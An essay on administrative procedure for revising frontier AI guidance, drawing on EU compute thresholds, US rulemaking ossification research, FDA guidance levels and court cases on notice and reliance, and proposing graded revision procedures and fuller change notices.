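Separating the annex from the main text makes frequent changes easier, so a regulator may be tempted to revise the annex too often. Developers would then wait for the next version, as they might if the whole text were being revised. But they could still invest in staff, secure facilities and the general method, which would remain useful after the annex changed.

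### Compute thresholds

The EU's threshold for general-purpose models shows how a number can change separately from the law. The AI Act's introductory recitals say that a model with at least a billion parameters (the values it learns during training), trained on a large amount of data, should count as showing significant generality. In its guidelines, the European Commission turns this description into an amount of compute, because compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

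The Commission raised its compute threshold tenfold without amending the Act or switching to a different measure. It proposed 10²² FLOP in its consultation draft and adopted 10²³ in the final guidelines, less than three months after the consultation opened. A billion-parameter model reaches the lower figure after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the higher one after about 17 trillion, using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token.

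This is encouraging but limited evidence for layers. The Commission raised the threshold before the final text appeared, when few developers could have relied on the old number. Raising a threshold also releases companies from duties, so lowering it to 10²² now would be a much harder test.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk is harder to change because it is in the Act itself. Models above it are presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission says in its guidelines that it expects that level of capability to change over time. As the most advanced models improve, a model trained on slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP may fall well behind them and still be presumed to carry systemic risk.

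A model's provider can contest its classification, but must supply the evidence and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can therefore make exceptions for individual models where the threshold fits badly. Diver warned that processing exceptions to a precise rule can use up much of the effort the rule was supposed to save. If many providers contest their classification, the Commission will have a good reason to change the threshold instead.

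Regulators also have to choose the right number to make easy to change. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. But the bill also fixed a minimum training cost of $100 million, which only the legislature could have changed. As computing became cheaper, increasingly powerful models could have cost less than that to train, and the agency could not have covered them by lowering the compute threshold.

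Sometimes the measure a rule relies on stops working. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*.

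AI could go the same way, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises policymakers to plan for replacing the measures behind thresholds as well as updating the numbers. An agency allowed to change only a compute figure may not be able to replace the measure. By contrast, the AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, as well as change thresholds, by delegated act. The Commission has already said that it may consider benchmarks for the general-purpose threshold in future.

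## Deciding how much procedure a revision needs

Splitting guidance into layers saves time only if the regulator can change an annex with less procedure than it needs to change a duty. Procedure means the steps between deciding on a change and publishing it, such as consulting the public, estimating costs and getting clearance from other officials. American lawyers have debated for more than thirty years whether such steps stop agencies from keeping their regulations up to date.

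### The ossification thesis

An American agency normally has to put a regulation through notice and comment. The process is quick as written, since even the explanation of the final text need only be "concise". McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that courts, presidents and Congress had added so much work to it that agencies were looking for ways around it, a problem known as ossification.

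McGarity put most of the blame on the courts. In the early 1970s, American judges began to take a "hard look" at regulations. They expected an agency to explain its decisions in detail, justify any departure from earlier ones and consider alternatives. Courts could strike down a regulation if the agency fell short, so agency staff spent much of their time building a record that would survive a lawsuit. Presidents also required agencies to clear regulations with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and to analyze costs and benefits. McGarity estimated that one such analysis could cost more than $2 million and take a year or more of one official's time. Congress required further analyses of paperwork and of the effects on small firms.

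These steps make every regulation more expensive, and an agency usually has to repeat them when it revises one. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has reasons to leave an outdated regulation alone, or to drop a proposal once opponents threaten to sue. It can also put the new policy into guidance, which requires few of these steps.

### What the Interior Department's records show

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested the thesis on data from all active federal agencies that wrote regulations between 1983 and 2006. Proposals that required extra steps, such as OMB review, did not take longer to become final, and some may have moved faster. This advantage seemed to shrink or reverse as proposals aged. The extra steps may not have caused the speed, since they tend to apply to regulations that the White House and Congress care about, and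 agencies work on those first.

These data begin after the supposed damage was done. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* allows a comparison with earlier decades. It traces the regulations proposed between 1950 and 1990 by the Department of the Interior, which manages public land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes. Yackee and Yackee found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final regulations, and compared the years before and after the end of 1975.

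| Measure | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals per year (counted from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |

The department proposed more regulations than before and abandoned hardly any more of them, but finishing a regulation took much longer. The researchers also found no general move towards press releases, internal orders or regulations issued without public comment. They concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and relatively weak.

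About four fifths of the increase in volume came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which went from 18 proposals a year to 50 after Congress made it responsible for listing endangered species in 1973. Proposals to list new species show that an agency can carry out a new task, but they are weak evidence of whether it keeps old texts current. McGarity told the researchers that they had compared agencies' output with past levels, when his claim was about how much agencies should have been producing.

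### The dispute over what to measure

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that most regulations are uncontroversial and nobody expects them to ossify. In his view, the problem affects the roughly 100 regulations a year that have major economic effects, and a count of everything the Interior Department issued hides them. He also thought the wrong periods had been compared, because the courts had already made the process burdensome before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of that burden in 1973 and 1978.

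Pierce's best argument is that Yackee and Yackee started measuring too late. They measured from the published proposal, but an agency that fears a lawsuit does much of its work before then. He cites a study of 90 EPA regulations in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing the proposal and another year and a half finishing the regulation. He applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its regulations took six to eight years in all. That conclusion is a stretch, because the EPA regulations covered toxic air pollution, and many of the Interior Department's covered simpler matters such as hunting seasons.

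Pierce proposes using the deadlines that Congress sets to judge whether an agency has taken too long. One study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines under the Clean Air Act. But Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet, so a missed deadline doesn't show that procedure caused the delay.

The evidence on courts is also less alarming than the thesis suggests. Jordan (2000) followed 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the main appeals court for federal regulation sent a regulation back to the agency. In all but five, the agency kept at least part of what it wanted, often by explaining its reasoning better. The study doesn't count regulations that agencies never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

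Procedure very probably slows controversial regulations, mostly before anyone outside the agency sees a draft. Pierce admits that nobody has measured this systematically for the regulations he cares about. The 2010 study found that economically significant regulations were no slower than others, but it too measured time only from the proposal onward.

### Whether agencies use guidance to avoid procedure

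Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, looked for signs that agencies issue guidance to avoid notice and comment. If they did, the ratio of guidance documents to regulations should rise near the end of a presidency, when little time is left. But in five agencies between 1996 and 2006, the ratio peaked at 11.4 in a president's third year and fell to 2.3 in the eighth. It was also slightly lower when agencies faced more congressional hearings or lawsuits. These are rough measures, and the figure for the eighth year comes from a single presidency.

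Raso then counted significant guidance documents, using lists that a 2007 order by President George W. Bush required agencies to publish. The agencies he could cover had 723 in effect in August 2008. They had issued 9,338 significant regulations since 1993, or about 13 for every guidance document. He concluded that agencies do not often use guidance to avoid procedure.

The count leaves out the FDA, even though companies follow its guidance unusually closely. Agencies also decided for themselves what was significant, although OMB could correct them. In *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against using guidance in place of regulation, reports much larger totals of more than 73,000 federal guidance materials in autumn 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022. Those totals include trivial documents, and you can't tell from them how many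 documents took the place of a regulation.

The exceptions in Raso's data are the most relevant to AI. The Department of Homeland Security had 39 significant guidance documents for every 100 significant regulations, compared with 8 across all the agencies. He explains that the department was new, had to act quickly after the September 2001 attacks and often lacked time for notice and comment. He doesn't count this as strategic avoidance, but the department used guidance because the normal procedure was too slow, which is close to what McGarity predicted. The AI Office is also new, and the technology it supervises changes quickly.

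### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies shows how fast a regulator could revise AI guidance. The Interior Department's records end in 1990 and cover only binding regulations. They also mix new regulations with revisions, although Wagner and colleagues' counts show that American agencies do revise existing regulations.

A pace that seems acceptable at the Interior Department could also be far too slow for AI. In the later period, about a third of the department's successful proposals took more than a year. If developers release 15 models a year, as in the earlier cost example, they would release all 15 under the old text during a one-year revision.

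Pierce's point about high stakes fits the AI Office well, because the office has only two main documents and developers will contest most of the important changes to either. But the courts he blames have no direct counterpart here, because EU courts don't give each new version of the Commission's guidelines an American-style hard look. The Commission's 2025 consultation was also quick, which suggests that consulting need not take long. Preparing a good draft will often take longer, particularly if someone first has to check whether a new test works.

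Some delay also comes from how an agency organises its staff. Interior Department officials told Yackee and Yackee that proposals could sit for months or years in the department's legal office, which some called a "black hole". The lawyers there gave priority to court cases. The AI Office could face the same delay if the lawyers who check revisions also handle enforcement, so it should assign some lawyers only to revisions or set a deadline for the checks.

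### What heavy and light procedure each protect

Procedure protects developers who have planned around the existing guidance. A developer that sees a draft months in advance can postpone a contract that the change would make useless, or show the regulator that a new test doesn't work. Longer procedure also tends to produce better explanations. The average final regulation from the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, grew from 849 words to 4,014 between the two periods. In 1959 the service could dismiss public comments with a single sentence saying it had considered everything relevant.

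During those same months, developers must work to a test that the regulator already knows is inadequate. Heavy procedure may also move decisions to politicians. Kovacs (2018) argues that as American agencies lost the ability to respond in time, presidents began making key decisions themselves. If the AI Office can't fix a bad test within a few months, developers have more reason to complain to commissioners or heads of government, who are likely to weigh concerns beyond the test itself.

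Light procedure lets a regulator revise guidance quickly, but its next leaders can undo the change just as quickly. Raso notes that American agency leaders stay for only 18 to 24 months on average, and that those who want a policy to last have a reason to put it in a regulation. To see how often new leaders reverse guidance, he checked how much of it the Bush administration had revised. He reports 11.8%, though his table shows 103 of 723 documents, or 14%. Two thirds of those revisions were at the Department of Transportation, and most of that department's revisions concerned technical details of aircraft safety.

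The real rate of reversal could be higher, because the lists contained only documents still in effect in 2008 and so would have left out any guidance that the Bush administration had withdrawn completely.

Rules about procedure can be just as short-lived. President Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. The first Trump administration set new limits on guidance, and the Biden administration revoked those too, as the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* recounts. The FDA's procedure has lasted much longer, probably because it has a firmer legal basis.

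### The FDA's two levels

The FDA adopted its procedure in response to a petition from a council of medical device makers in Indiana, which complained about how the agency developed and issued guidance. The agency first published the procedure as a set of policies called *Good Guidance Practices*. Congress put the main requirements into a statute in 1997, and the agency then wrote them into a binding regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, with *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Good Guidance Practices* (2000). FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019) reproduces the regulation.

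A document is Level 1 if it gives the agency's first interpretation of a legal requirement, makes more than a minor change, or covers complex scientific or highly controversial issues. Everything else is Level 2, mostly existing practice and minor changes.

For Level 1 guidance, the FDA publishes a draft, invites comments and considers them before it issues the final version. It may also hold a public meeting or consult an advisory committee. It can skip prior comment if it decides that this is "not feasible or appropriate". In that case the guidance takes effect immediately, and the agency takes comments afterwards and revises the text if necessary. Level 2 guidance also takes effect without prior comment. The agency posts all its guidance online, and anyone can comment on any document at any time.

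The regulation also bars the agency from using less formal means, such as a speech or a letter to one company, to tell a broad audience about a new expectation for the first time. The AI Office needs a similar ban. Otherwise, if revising the guidelines becomes slow, its staff may start announcing new expectations on Q&A pages, much as McGarity thought agencies would turn from regulations to guidance.

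The FDA's system has weaknesses that an AI regulator shouldn't copy. The agency decides for itself which level applies and when to use the exception. It issues most Level 2 documents without a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so companies have to watch its website. To avoid the FDA's problem with unfinished drafts, an AI regulator could have every draft expire after six months unless the regulator has issued the final version or published a reason for extending it.

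Two levels are also too few for AI. Almost any change to a test of dangerous capabilities involves complex science, so it would fall into Level 1 alongside a new duty.

### Four grades of revision

A regulator could expand the FDA's approach into four grades, based on what a revision would change for the developer it affects most. The times below are suggestions, counted from the first published draft or notice. The last column again assumes 15 model releases a year.

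| Grade | Test | Procedure | Time | Releases in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Nobody who followed the old text has to do anything differently | Approval by someone outside the drafting team, then publication | Days | 0 |
| Clarification | The wording settles a real doubt, and developers need at most to update documents or rerun or rescore existing tests | Two weeks for objections | 1 month | About 1 |
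| Change of method | The same models must achieve the same result, but at least one developer has to do new work | Published draft, six weeks for comments, written reply | 4 months | 5 |
| New duty | The revision changes which companies or models a duty covers, or what result they must achieve | Full notice and comment, with estimates of cost and risk and a decision at the highest level | 9 months | About 11 |

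Officials should work through the tests from the bottom of the table up, first asking whether the revision changes who is covered or what result is required. They should call it a correction only after ruling out everything else, so that doubtful cases get more procedure. Removing a duty counts as adding one, because the people the old duty protected have as much at stake as the developers.

How much procedure a revision needs depends on its consequences, not the reason for it. Correcting a compute formula would need the full procedure if it brought another model under the duties for systemic risk, but fixing a broken cross-reference would not. A change to a number in an annex can count as a clarification if developers only have to rescore old results and no model needs stronger or weaker safeguards as a result.

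An American mining case shows why clarifications need a strict test. Mine owners had to report "diagnosed" cases of lung disease, but they disagreed about what counted as a diagnosis. Without notice and comment, the mine safety agency decided that an X-ray showing a particular level of disease counted. A court accepted this as a clarification, though Raso thinks the court could have written an equally convincing decision the other way. Under the scheme above, the agency would have needed more procedure, because some owners presumably had to start reporting cases they had left out.

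### Keeping a large change from passing as a small one

Even honest officials will be tempted to choose too low a grade when they are in a hurry. The best safeguard is probably a right to object. The regulator would publish the grade with the old and new wording, and give developers, independent evaluators and groups that speak for people at risk ten working days to challenge the grade. For a correction, this period could run after the correction is published, so that obvious mistakes can be fixed without delay.

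An objector would have to describe one specific thing that a developer could do under the old text but not the new one, or the reverse. If the example is correct, the revision moves to the grade that fits it. Someone outside the drafting team should judge the example within a week, because developers could otherwise use objections to stall any change they dislike. Treating a change of method as a new duty would add five months, during which developers would release about six more models under the old test.

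The right to object won't stop a regulator from making a large change in small steps. Suppose it shortens a required test from eight weeks to four, one week at a time. Each step might look minor, but together they halve the test. The regulator should therefore add up all changes to the same requirement over the previous 12 months and choose the grade that fits the total.

Calling a requirement voluntary shouldn't lower its grade either. In the 1990s OSHA offered to inspect workplaces less often if employers met conditions it had no power to impose directly. A court ruled in 1999 that OSHA should have used notice and comment, because the benefit was so large that employers effectively had no choice. By the same reasoning, if a revision to the Code of Practice adds a condition for keeping signatories' enforcement advantages, the AI Office should treat that condition as a new duty.

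The scheme also needs protection, since a new director could drop a procedure that exists only on a web page. The Commission could adopt the scheme by formal decision and require a public consultation before changing it. A later Commission could still repeal it, but developers and evaluators would notice.

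## Giving notice and reasons for a change

Developers can go through a long consultation and still not know why the regulator changed the guidance, or how much of their earlier work still counts. The EPA's notices on chemical tests, for example, gave only the new wording. Courts in the United States and the EU expect a public body to give some explanation when it changes its stated view, though less than developers might hope for, especially when the view appeared only in guidance.

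### What American courts require

The leading American case concerned swearing on live television. For almost thirty years, the FCC had generally not punished broadcasters for isolated, non-literal swear words. Its 2001 guidance to broadcasters said that a "passing or fleeting" reference tended to weigh against a finding of indecency. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC declared that a single swear word could be indecent. It then found two Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003 indecent, but imposed no penalty.

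An appeals court overturned findings the FCC had made under a new policy because the agency had not explained why its reasons for the old policy no longer held. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The majority held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. An agency sometimes owes a fuller explanation, for example when the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

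An AI regulator would often be in the first of those situations. If it recommended a test of dangerous biological knowledge in 2025 because the test worked, then dropped it in 2027 because it didn't, it would have to explain what it had learned in between. The Court excused the FCC from producing a study of how swearing harms children, since nobody could run one, but distinguished such a study from data that an agency can easily get. A regulator can usually rerun an AI test, so it would have less of an excuse for not producing data.

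In a part of the opinion that three other justices joined, Justice Scalia wrote that "significant political pressure from Congress" had spurred the FCC's change, but he did not treat that pressure as a reason to strike the change down. A revision made under political pressure can therefore be lawful if the agency also gives good reasons for it.

In 2012 the Court set aside the findings against Fox because the company had no fair notice of the new policy when it aired the programmes. It decided *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) in the same week. For decades, drug companies had treated the representatives who visit doctors as salespeople exempt from overtime pay, and the Department of Labor had never objected. In 2009 the Department began to argue, in briefs filed in other parties' lawsuits, that the representatives did qualify for overtime. The Court refused to defer to this reading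 because doing so would have caused "unfair surprise", exposing companies to large liabilities for conduct that predated it. The AI Office would create the same kind of surprise if it first revealed its reading of a clause when accusing a developer of breaking it.

Agencies don't have to consult anyone before they change an interpretation. In 2006 the Department of Labor wrote in an opinion letter that mortgage loan officers were exempt from overtime pay. In 2010 it withdrew the letter and said, without notice and comment, that they were not exempt. One appeals court had long required notice and comment for such reversals, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Congress lets agencies issue interpretations without notice and comment, so they can change them the same way. Employers that had followed the 2006 letter in good faith still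 had a defence against claims for back pay, because Congress had written one into the wage laws. A legislature could do the same for developers that follow AI guidance.

Agencies must consider how people have relied on the old policy. A 2012 memorandum from the Department of Homeland Security let people who had come to the United States as children apply for temporary protection from deportation and permission to work. About 700,000 people depended on the programme when the department decided to end it in 2017. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled against the department because it had ignored their reliance and had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits. The government argued that the memorandum had said it gave nobody any rights, but the Court answered that, although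 such a disclaimer might weaken people's reliance, the department still had to consider that reliance. An American AI regulator would probably have to do the same, even if its guidance was labelled "non-binding".

### The e-cigarette applications

The closest American case to a dispute over revised technical guidance concerns e-cigarettes. Makers had to show the FDA that selling their products would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA told them in 2018 that it would not require any specific studies, and in its 2019 guidance that they could offer alternatives to long-term research. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products.

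In July 2021, after the application deadline, the FDA wrote in an internal memorandum that an application had a "fatal flaw" if it included neither a randomised trial nor a study that followed the same users over time. A second memorandum in August was more flexible, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency then rejected applications from about 320 companies. It had called their plans for keeping products away from teenagers "critical", but "for the sake of efficiency" it did not assess them. It did not issue its binding regulation on what applications must contain until October, after those rejections.

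An appeals court called the FDA's rejection of weaker evidence a surprise switch. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court on most points. It found that the FDA had never committed to accepting weaker evidence, so rejecting it was not a change of position. The FDA did not contest that it had been wrong to ignore the marketing plans, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether that error mattered.

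The FDA's vagueness helped it win. The Court wrote that the agency had been "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what it wanted. Justice Sotomayor thought the agency had reasonably left companies some flexibility. On either view, an agency that makes few specific commitments is harder to fault for departing from them, so this line of cases gives regulators a reason to keep guidance vague.

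The Court also gave little weight to the companies' reliance on the FDA's guidance, which they said had led them to expect more lenient treatment for refillable devices than for cartridges. It said that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not serious reliance, and pointed to an earlier case in which the reliance had lasted decades. The European Commission's AI guidelines are less than 18 months old, so no developer could have relied on them for nearly that long. The Court also left open whether its requirements for a change of position apply to non-binding guidance. It assumed that they do because neither side had argued otherwise.

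*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the doctrine of deference that had decided the electric motor case. Courts had seldom applied that doctrine to informal guidance, so its end matters more for regulations than for guidance. But judges now decide for themselves what any statute means, and they find an agency's reading more persuasive if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it since. Each change of interpretation therefore makes the agency's guidance less persuasive in court. Agencies keep more freedom where Congress has left them a choice, for instance with a word like "appropriate". *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, treats the e-cigarette ruling as a reminder that courts still defer to agencies in other respects.

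All these cases concern federal agencies. State administrative law governs the offices that handle frontier AI in California and New York, so those offices can use the cases only as a guide to what American judges consider fair.

### What EU law protects

EU law protects "legitimate expectations", which means that a public body may have to honour expectations it has created. In the main case on guidelines, makers of heating pipes had run a cartel before the European Commission published guidelines in 1998 with a new method for calculating fines. The companies argued that the Commission could not apply the new method to their earlier conduct.

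Companies that challenged fines set under new guidelines lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). The Court held that businesses cannot legitimately expect the Commission to keep a policy that it has discretion to change. It accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment can, in principle, apply to guidelines on fines, so it also considered whether the companies could have foreseen the change. It decided that they could, because the Commission had always been free to raise fines within the legal limit, and because professionals should take legal advice about the risks of their business. A frontier developer would find it even harder to claim surprise, since the Commission says in its AI guidelines that it may amend or withdraw them.

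Some of the companies had cooperated with the investigation because the Commission had promised lower fines in a notice. The Court held that they could expect the promised percentage reduction, but not a particular method of calculating the fine before the reduction. Signatories of the Code of Practice are probably in a similar position. They have been told that signing may reduce a fine, but that doesn't entitle them to a fine of any particular size.

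Under the judgment, the Commission also limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them in a particular case, it risks breaching the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. Petit argues in *Rebates and Article 102 TFEU* that this "self-binding" duty required the Commission to apply its 2009 guidance on abuse of dominance in every such case it opened afterwards.

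This protects developers from being singled out, but the Commission can still change the guidelines for everyone. The protection is probably strongest where guidelines describe how the Commission will use its own powers, for example in setting fines. But much of the AI guidelines explains what the Act means, and the Commission can't commit itself to a reading that the Court later rejects.

Informal reassurance gives developers little protection when guidance changes. In a dispute with the Commission, included in Nordic Procurement Enforcement's collection of rulings, Deloitte pointed to the Commission's standard practice. An EU court repeated that nobody can claim a legitimate expectation without "precise assurances" from the administration. A developer told in a meeting that its tests "look fine" should therefore not count on that remark after a revision.

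### Challenging guidelines in court

EU courts annul only acts that are meant to be legally binding, which makes guidelines hard to challenge. The French Banking Federation faced this problem when it objected to European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks design and sell products to consumers. The French bank supervisor had announced in September 2017 that it complied with the guidelines, so the federation challenged that announcement in a French court two months later. The French court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021).

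The banks could not challenge the guidelines directly, but the Court agreed to review their validity because a national court had asked it to. The commentary *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française* calls this "rather ambiguous", since the Court accepted that the guidelines had no binding effects and then reviewed them anyway. The supervisor, ACPR, reported in *The Court of Justice of the European Union validates the European Banking* (2021) that the Court had upheld the guidelines.

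The case took three years and eight months, in which developers releasing 15 models a year, as in the earlier examples, would release about 55. They may not be able to use this route, because it starts with a dispute in a national court and the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. A developer would more likely have to wait for the Commission to decide against it, and then argue that the decision was based on a misreading of the Act.

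In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on platforms that make users either pay or consent to tracking. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the opinion (EUR-Lex, *Meta Platforms Ireland v EDPB*, 2024). The court dismissed the case in April 2025. An official European Union notice describes the opinion as "not open to challenge", and CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta’s challenge to EDPB’s ‘consent or pay’ opinion* reports that the court found the rest of the case manifestly unfounded.

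The law on challenging non-binding opinions could still change. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union let WhatsApp challenge one of the board's binding decisions. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks the reasoning may extend to non-binding opinions. That seems optimistic, because the decision WhatsApp challenged was binding. Meta's appeal, reported in MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025), is a better test, but there seems to be no ruling yet.

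Barczentewicz objects in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* that the "non-binding" label shields influential guidance from review, and that any indirect review will probably come too late. The banks' experience supports his point about timing.

### Lawful changes that still unsettle compliance

Courts mostly protect companies from punishment for what they did before a change. The problem for developers is usually that a revision makes work they have already paid for less useful. A regulator could probably cause that loss lawfully in either system. In the United States, it would have to acknowledge the change, give a good reason and consider the developer's reliance, but it could then decide that the reason outweighed the reliance.

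Winning in court may not help a developer much. American courts usually send a badly explained decision back to the agency, which can often reach the same result with a better explanation. By then, the developer would have spent months not knowing which version of the guidance to follow.

A regulator can survive a lawsuit with a short notice, but it should tell developers more than the law requires if it wants them to keep investing in compliance.

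### What a fuller notice contains

The notice should show the old and new text side by side. A marked-up copy shows which words changed, but compliance teams also need to know how each change affects their work. A hypothetical revision to a cyber test might look like this.

| Old text | New text | What a developer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the model on the listed cyber tasks before release. | Test the model on the listed cyber tasks before release, with the software tools its users will have. | Rerun the tests with the tools attached |
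| An outside evaluator should confirm the results. | An outside evaluator with no financial stake in the developer should confirm the results. | Replace the evaluator if it holds shares in the developer; otherwise nothing |
| Keep the results for two years. | No change | Nothing |

The third column commits the regulator to an interpretation. If the regulator later demands more than the column describes, everyone can see that it has changed its position again. This partly removes the legal advantage the FDA gained from being vague.

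The regulator should then give its evidence, including what it believed when it wrote the old text, what it has learned since and who asked for the change. In the cyber example, it could report that three models failed most of the tasks without tools but completed them with tools. Some results would help attackers, so the regulator may have to summarise them in the notice and share the details only with reviewers it trusts.

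The regulator can also say what evidence would make it revise the text again. For example, it might announce that it will replace the tasks once most new models complete 90% of them. Developers can track that figure and estimate how long their investment will last. A published trigger won't always remove their reason to delay investing, but it lets them spend more freely while the figure is still low.

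To consider reliance properly, the regulator has to know what developers have spent. It can ask them in the consultation which contracts, tools and results the draft would make useless. Suppose five developers report spending a total of $60 million on the old cyber test, and $45 million of that paid for staff and equipment they will still use. The regulator should then state in the notice that the revision wastes about $15 million and explain why the better test is worth that loss. Developers have a reason to exaggerate these figures, so the regulator should ask for invoices or contracts. It should also give less weight to money a developer spent after seeing the draft.

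The notice should then list the alternatives the regulator rejected, with a sentence or two on each. For most revisions, the alternatives include leaving the text alone, clarifying it, applying the change only to new models, and letting individual developers use a different method. The Department of Homeland Security lost its case partly because it hadn't considered an intermediate option. The Commission's claim that it had no real options to compare for the Omnibus was weak for a similar reason.

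The most useful part of a notice for developers is probably a list of what they need not redo. Developers have a strong incentive to be cautious, so without one, some will repeat tests the regulator did not want repeated, while others will do nothing and hope their earlier work still counts. The wording matters because EU law protects only precise assurances. A developer can do little with "The Office will take earlier work into account," but can plan around, and might be able to enforce, "The Office will accept results from the 2025 version of the test for any model released before 1 March."

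Regulators have reasons to resist such a detailed notice. In the United States, every extra statement gives opponents something to attack in court, which McGarity partly blamed for ossification. This matters less in the EU, where guidelines are hard to challenge directly, although a precise assurance could still constrain the Commission. Nobody seems to have measured whether better notices improve compliance, so the case for them rests on interviews such as Parrillo's. But writing one should take little extra work, because the regulator needs most of the information to make a sensible decision anyway.

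### Drafts and what consultation changes

In a 2017 recommendation that drew on Parrillo's research, ACUS advised agencies to consider, each time they adopt or change a policy statement, whether to involve the public and how. They can hold meetings or webinars, use an advisory committee, or invite written comments with or without replying to them. ACUS told agencies to weigh the information and acceptance they would gain against the cost and delay, and to consider inviting comments afterwards if they don't consult beforehand. In 2019, ACUS gave similar advice for documents that interpret the law.

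ACUS suggested, among other ways to deal with unfinished drafts, that agencies state in each one that they will automatically adopt or withdraw it after a certain time. Automatic withdrawal, like the six-month expiry proposed earlier, seems safer for AI because automatic adoption would let a regulator put a draft into effect without answering the comments on it.

Once a regulator publishes a draft, developers have to decide whether to start building to it. Leahey's 2026 study for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, offers the best evidence on how risky that is. Leahey used software to extract every sentence in American federal regulations that sets out what someone must, must not or may do, then compared 954 drafts with their final versions, from 2016 to 2026.

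Only 32% of the obligations in the drafts survived in recognisable wording. About 13,700 disappeared, and about 2,050 appeared in modified form. The final texts also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the drafts, so between 40% and 50% of the obligations in the final texts were new. Fewer than 1% of the surviving obligations changed in force, for example from "must" to "may".

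These numbers probably exaggerate how much the substance changed. The software compared wording, so an obligation that an agency kept but heavily rewrote would count as both removed and new. Leahey acknowledges that some obligations may have survived in substance, though he argues that rewriting can itself change what a court thinks a text requires. The comparison also can't show that public comments caused the changes, since agencies may have changed their minds for other reasons.

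At the Treasury, 57% of obligations survived, compared with 19% at the Interior Department. Leahey suggests that some agencies may do more work on a text before they publish it. The study covers binding regulations, so guidance could be more or less stable. The one relevant AI example also changed between draft and final text, with the Commission raising its general-purpose threshold tenfold.

A developer should be slow to build anything expensive to comply with draft guidance. The regulator can help by marking each part of the draft as firm, open or one of several options. It should use "firm" sparingly, because developers will soon ignore the label if the parts it marks change too often.

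The final notice should compare the new text with the draft as well as with the old version. In the United States, a final regulation must be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, so agencies can't add anything that nobody could have expected. The Commission's guidelines aren't subject to this rule. If the AI Office wants to add a demanding requirement that wasn't in the draft, it should first publish that requirement for another two or three weeks of comment.

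Leahey's method would be a good basis for these comparisons. It breaks each obligation into who acts, whether they must or may, what they do, and what they do it to. A regulator that listed its requirements this way would be less likely to miss a change like OSHA's switch from "should" to "shall".

### When only a few developers can comment

Consultation also lets companies try to shape the text in their favour. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, is a particular danger when those companies know far more than anyone else. Frontier developers employ many of the people who could judge a new test. Independent evaluators know a lot too, but some depend on developers for contracts or access to models, which may make them reluctant to criticise.

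Ignoring the developers would be worse, because they will often be right about what works. As with requests for revision, the regulator should give most weight to results that an outside reviewer can reproduce, even if only one developer supplies them.

Outside reviewers need money and access. Ten reviewers at $20,000 each would cost $200,000, as much as a single annex change in the earlier example and a tiny fraction of what developers spend on tests. The regulator should publish any contracts or shares that tie a reviewer to a developer. When a developer can't publish its results for commercial or security reasons, it can show them in confidence to the reviewers, who can then publish their conclusion. Otherwise, developers could easily win arguments by citing confidential data that nobody else can check.

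Consultations also work better when they separate technical questions from questions about acceptable risk. Specialists have to judge whether a cyber test gives the same result twice, but groups that represent hospitals or power companies don't need to know how the test works to say how much extra help to attackers the public should tolerate from a model. If a regulator puts both kinds of question in one technical document, most of the responses to both will come from developers.

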